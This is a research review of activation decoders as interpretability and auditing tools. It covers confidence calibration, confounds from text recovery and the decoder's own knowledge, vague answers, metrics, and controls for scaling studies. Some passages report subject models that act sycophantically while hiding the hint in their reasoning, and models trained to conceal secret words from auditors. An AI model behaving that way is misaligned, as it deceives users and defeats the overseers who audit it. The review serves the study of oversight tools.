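Torrielli and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a decoder's confidence indicates when its answers are correct. They compared five measures of confidence: the probability of the written answer, the share of 20 repeated answers that agree, the probability of the best word on the list, a number from 0 to 100 that the decoder gives when asked, and a comparison of the probabilities of five fixed labels from "very low" to "very high". The table gives each measure's AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

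| Confidence measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 20 words | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.813 |
| Stated number | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |

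The choice of 20 words is best for all four decoders, and the stated number is nearly useless for all of them. Gemma-2-9B gave 100 almost every time. Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong, so the larger model had not learned to report its own uncertainty. This result holds across both families despite their differences, so it is more dependable than any comparison of the decoders' accuracy.

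An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of 20 words. For free-form answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among repeated answers, and they found that five secret words with known answers were enough to tune how much randomness to use. This method requires 20 answers instead of one. With more known answers, an auditor can rescale the probability of a single answer and do about as well.

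One measure does look better in the larger decoders. The calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) for the label "very high" is 0.069 and 0.088 in the 27-billion-parameter decoders, compared with 0.425 and 0.181 in the smaller ones. Larger language models might be better at using such labels. But this pattern, too, comes from two pairs of models that differ in generation, training and layer. A measure can also have a low calibration error merely because its typical value happens to be near the decoder's accuracy.

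## What a higher score may measure instead

A decoder can answer correctly using only what an ordinary reader could learn from the same text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) tested the decoders that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3. On three tasks where recovering the text does not help, the decoders did little or no better than guessing.

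These tests cover finished decoders, so they don't show how scores change with scale. But a decoder may get better at using the shortcuts they exposed if it is larger or trained on more data or more kinds of task. Its score would then rise even if it read the subject model's state no better.

### The released decoders on harder tasks

In most of the tests, the subject model is Qwen3-32B, and the decoder receives activations from halfway through it. In one task, the subject has to answer an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, and the decoder has to predict its answer. The decoder kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The right number may have been among the decoder's next most probable answers, but Jakkli and colleagues did not check.

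The sycophancy task uses about 200 prompts on which the subject reliably switches from answer A to answer B when the user hints at a preference. The subject's written reasoning defends B without mentioning the hint. Given activations from the whole reply, the decoder separated sycophantic from ordinary replies with an AUC of 0.60 (0.55 in the post's summary), where guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe reached 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers scored the probe on its own training data.

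For the third task, they wrote 25 pairs of problems. One version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its area. They collected activations over 54 neutral phrases from the replies, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the decoder whether the model was missing information.

| Prompt | Words at the tokens read | Decoder reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
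| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the reply to the complete prompt | 57% |

When the subject model used its own words, the decoder reported a gap more often if there was one. When the words were the same with and without a gap, this difference disappeared, and the decoder gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It never named the missing fact. The test is hard to pass because a neutral phrase may carry little trace of the gap, and copying in words from a confident reply may also have changed the subject model's state.

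The decoders did better on tasks closer to their training. The next table compares them with a language model that is given only the text of the tokens whose activations the decoders read. F1 measures the overlap between predicted and actual tokens.

| Task | Decoder | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Choose why the model is changing course (4 options) | 66% | 47% |
| Predict the preceding tokens (F1) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
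| Predict the following tokens (F1) | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The gap in the multiple-choice result is only about three questions out of 15. Steering gave better evidence. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" vector to the subject's activations, the decoder's output mentioned "the mysteries of the sea", while another language model still classified the subject's text as normal.

### Recovering the text

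In one problem, the subject had to verify that 17 × 23 = 391. It used an algebraic identity and then wrote "Wait". The decoder, given activations from the last few tokens, answered that the assistant was exploring algebraic identities. Jakkli and colleagues then rewrote the reasoning so that the model checked the last digit instead, but left the final tokens unchanged. The decoder now answered that the model was unsure about the result "beyond the last digit".

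The decoder may have produced that result simply by recovering words from the edited text, which mentions the "units digit" just before the tokens that supplied the activations. Attention could have carried those words forward, so the result doesn't establish that the decoder was following the subject's reasoning. The researchers made 15 edits of this kind. The decoder updated its answer correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a word from just before the tokens it read.

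Their larger test of the same question covered 2,300 points where the subject changed course. About 10 per cent of the decoder's explanations were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed those that a language model could also give from the preceding text, roughly 100 remained, or 4 per cent of the total.

Text inversion can account for much more of the success on easier tests. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary Llama model given these reconstructions averaged 64 per cent on six kinds of factual question, while a LatentQA decoder reading the activations directly from the same layer averaged 61 per cent. The decoder may not work by reconstructing the text and answering from it, but success on these questions cannot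 show that it does anything more.

Context prediction trains text inversion directly, because its correct answers are the neighbouring tokens. Suppose an ordinary model with the full text can answer 64 per cent of a test's questions, and a decoder can answer them only when it has recovered the text. The decoder then scores 32 per cent if it recovers half of the texts and 64 per cent if it recovers all of them. As training data increases, its score rises and then levels off at the share of questions that can be answered from the text, even if the activations contain much more information.

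As tasks are added, scores jump when context prediction enters the training mixture, so an experimenter may mistake the benefit of practice at recovering text for a benefit of variety. Larger decoders probably recover text more accurately and reason better from what they recover, so their scores rise too.

Longer training can also favour copying over description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several scores while training autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. Every score improved over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction of the activations kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the subject had solved a mathematics problem and when a passage of prose was written. The researchers point out that an autoencoder can satisfy the training objective by repeating the input word for word, so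 details that help an auditor but don't improve reconstruction may drop out.

Supplying more activations made copying easier. When the decoder received activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, the longest run its output shared with the text rose from an average of 2.8 tokens to 11.2.

### The decoder's own knowledge

A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may be able to answer a question without the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked decoders whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The decoder is a fine-tuned Qwen, so it had learned the same facts. Over three topics with three trials each, it detected censorship 5 times out of 9 with the activations and 7 times out of 9 without them. An ordinary Qwen given the transcript also detected it 5 times. The sample is small,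 but the activations weren't necessary. The researchers suspect that training as a decoder partly removes the model's reluctance to discuss these subjects.

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a test about invented people, in 2025 to isolate this problem. The original test had three versions. In the first, the facts matched stereotypes about the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the people and the facts were pure fantasy. The table gives accuracy on the country of origin.

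| Version | LatentQA decoder | Ordinary Llama given the prompt as text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Facts shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

Most of the decoder's success disappeared when a name gave no clue to the country. When the decoder read activations from the subject model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones.

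The researchers also did the reverse, training the decoder but not the subject on fantasy facts. A decoder that drew its answers only from the subject's activations should have failed, but this one scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute. Guessing explains part of that, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but it can hardly explain the higher scores.

This confound is most serious when comparing decoders of different sizes. A larger decoder stores more facts, so its score on ordinary facts would rise even if it ignored the activations. On shuffled facts, its score could fall, because stronger associations between names and countries may make it more likely to give the stereotypical answer. With more data or more kinds of question, the confound would probably raise scores early, as the decoder learns the format and declines fewer questions, and then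 change them little.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test, in which training on the full mixture raised the accuracy of open models' decoders from about 5 to 14 per cent. Neither text inversion nor the decoders' own knowledge can explain a score that far above guessing, because the prompt held only a name and the decoders had never seen the facts. Broader training therefore does seem to help decoders recover some facts that exist only in the modified subject's weights, though they are still wrong about six times out of seven.

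They also tried a test that removes most of the influence of the text. They ran an original and a modified model on the same prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the decoder the difference. Its descriptions helped an auditing agent identify what the modified model had trained on, such as risky financial advice. The agent's average grade was 2 out of 5, about the same as with an earlier method. A grade of 2 means the agent found the right subject area but didn't notice anything wrong with the model.

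### Answers too vague to be wrong

When Jakkli and colleagues asked decoders what the subject model was uncertain about, a frequent answer was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which is true of almost any difficult mathematics problem. Across 33 varied pieces of reasoning, a judge model classed 49.4 per cent of the decoders' answers as vague or generic. More specific answers were often absurd. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, one answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

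A decoder can score higher with a lenient judge by giving vaguer answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of vague answers and 60 per cent of specific ones. A decoder that gives vague answers half of the time scores 75 per cent, and one that gives them 80 per cent of the time scores 84 per cent, although its answers are less informative.

Training a decoder on more questions that the activations cannot answer encourages vague answers and can therefore raise the score. Adding a kind of task that demands specific answers could lower the score, making useful variety look harmful. A larger decoder may write generalities that fit the question better, which could also raise its score. The same distortions occur under a judge that penalises errors but gives little credit for detail.

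Bazzani and Mossing produced this effect by accident when they penalised false claims throughout training. One test passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary autoencoder's description wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The penalised autoencoder's description mentioned an academic event in a "likely university setting", which was more accurate because it no longer named a university. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase of training mostly avoided the problem.

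Generic words can inflate scores even on a test with one exact answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often descriptions of secret-word models mentioned each word. For one subject family, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of models with a different secret word. If "book" appeared in 60 per cent of the descriptions of the model whose secret word was "book", only 20 points of that score would be evidence that the decoder had read the secret word.

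### Accuracy and AUC

A decoder can also look worse than it is. On Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy task, the decoder's tendency to answer "No" left accuracy at 0.50 despite an AUC of 0.83. They argue that this tendency explains some of the disappointing results.

AUC ignores the written answer and compares the probabilities behind it. For example, a decoder might give "Yes" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.12 for four sycophantic replies, and 0.25, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03 for four ordinary ones. Every value is below one half, so the decoder always answers "No" and is right half of the time. But the sycophantic reply has the higher value in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a sycophantic and an ordinary reply, so the AUC is 14/16, or about 0.88.

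Now suppose that further training makes "Yes" more probable everywhere, so that every reply that was above 0.20 is now above 0.50. The decoder now gets six of the eight replies right, which raises its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75. The order of the replies hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.88. The extra data would appear to bring a large gain if we plotted accuracy, but none if we plotted AUC. The wording of the question has a similar effect. Bauer and colleagues report that asking whether a reply is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stays fairly stable.

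This reply does not fully answer the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUC. If they computed it from the written answers rather than the probabilities, a tendency to answer "No" would still have pulled it towards 0.5. The two tests also used different subject models and questions. Jakkli and colleagues describe a set of only ten prompts with the hint and ten without. With 20 cases, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.35 to 0.85, so the two results may not conflict.

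AUC is the better measure for a scaling curve on yes-or-no questions, but it overstates what a user gets. Someone with a single suspicious reply and no labelled cases to compare it with will see only the answer "No".

### Giving a model the text instead

Bauer and colleagues briefly tried a more direct check. They trained a model on the same objective as the decoder, but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of the activations. It did about as well as the decoder. They reported this in a footnote because they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and weren't confident enough in the result to present it as strong evidence.

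This is plausible because the decoder is a copy of the subject and can compute much the same activations by reading the same text. If the result held on every task, they write, decoders would have no advantage for monitoring but would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model.

Their own backtracking test is slightly more favorable to the decoder. When asked why the subject was about to change course, the decoder matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text once it had activations from 20 tokens, and did better with 50. But that text reader had no special training for the task, unlike the one in the footnote.

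*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-based tools help strong language models predict how a subject model's behaviour would respond to changes in its prompt. With only the transcript, three predictor models reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82. None of them improved when also given the tools, for either subject model (Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B), and Gemini got worse with two of the tools.

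How the descriptions compare with the text also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings, Qwen did better with an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. So the activations revealed information that Qwen could not report but that a better reader could get from the text.

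### Blind spots for a familiar concept

More training data can also make a decoder worse at finding what an auditor is looking for. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained decoders on the usual questions and answers, but with activations from these modified models. An auditor who has only a suspect model might do the same, hoping to get a decoder specialized for that model.

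The table gives the results for subjects trained only on the word game, and in the version where they give hints.

| Source of the decoder's training activations | Names the hidden word |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% |

Training a decoder on any modified model lowered its score by 23 points, and training it on one with the same secret as the subject lowered it by another 36. When a subject hid both "leaf" and "moon", a decoder trained on the leaf model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the moon decoder did the reverse. Every decoder did worse on subjects that had learned to refuse outright, and the differences between decoders were smaller.

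Information about the word the subject was hiding had reached the decoder. A linear probe on the decoder's late layers could still identify the word with above 90 per cent accuracy on hints, although the probe may partly have been recognising the individual subject models. Switching off the decoder's trained weights in layers 18 to 23 made the right word more probable again. The failing decoders were often confident in their wrong answers, so the confidence measures that Torrielli and colleagues tested might not detect these errors.

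A plausible cause is that the hidden word leaves a trace in every training activation but never helps answer a training question. The decoder can then lower its loss by ignoring the trace, and more examples from the same subject would reinforce this. Test loss on new examples from that subject would keep falling, but the decoder could also get worse at identifying the hidden word.

This is a prediction, because Bersia and Gaintseva did not vary the amount of data. It rests on five words and one model family. It suggests that varying the subjects that supply the activations may matter as well as varying the tasks. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, an online summary of the work, they propose training on a mix of many subjects as a remedy, but they have not yet tested it.

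### Controls for a scaling curve

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the tests on Qwen3, recommends two standard checks, which are to use tasks that text inversion cannot solve and to run the decoder without activations. Experimenters need these checks at every point on a scaling curve, because a decoder can also get better at using shortcuts as it is scaled up. The scores below are invented.

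| Training examples | Correct activations | Shuffled activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 25 | 52 |
| 1,000,000 | 58 | 41 | 60 |

With more data, the decoder's score rises by 18 points when it is given the right activations and by 16 when they are shuffled, so the advantage of having the right activations has grown by only 2 points. The decoder is now close to the model that reads the text but still scores below it, so there is no sign yet that it can do better than the text alone allows.

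For the text-only baseline, the experimenter trains a model the same size as the decoder on the same questions and answers, and gives it all the text the subject model had processed up to the point where the activations were taken. A shorter extract would put the baseline at an unfair disadvantage, because attention can carry information forward from any earlier token. A much stronger text-only model is worth adding as a second comparison, since it shows whether a user needs the activations at all.

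Shuffling means giving the decoder activations from another example in the same test. This is better than removing the activations, because a decoder that has never run without them may behave oddly when they are missing. In a balanced yes-or-no test, half of the randomly swapped activations would come from a case with the same answer, so the experimenter should swap only between cases with different answers.

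The remaining control, like the context test in AObench, uses pairs of cases in which the decoder reads activations from the same words in different contexts and the correct answers are opposite. A pair counts only if the decoder gets both answers right. A decoder that recovers only those words scores zero, but one that recovers earlier text carried forward by attention could still pass, as may have happened with the "units digit".

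Secret-word models can show whether a decoder does more than recover the input text, because different models can process exactly the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three modified versions of one model this way and got three different answers from a single text, which recovering the text cannot explain. Repeating that test with decoders that differ in amount of training data, number of tasks or model size would show whether scores still rise when better text recovery cannot raise them.
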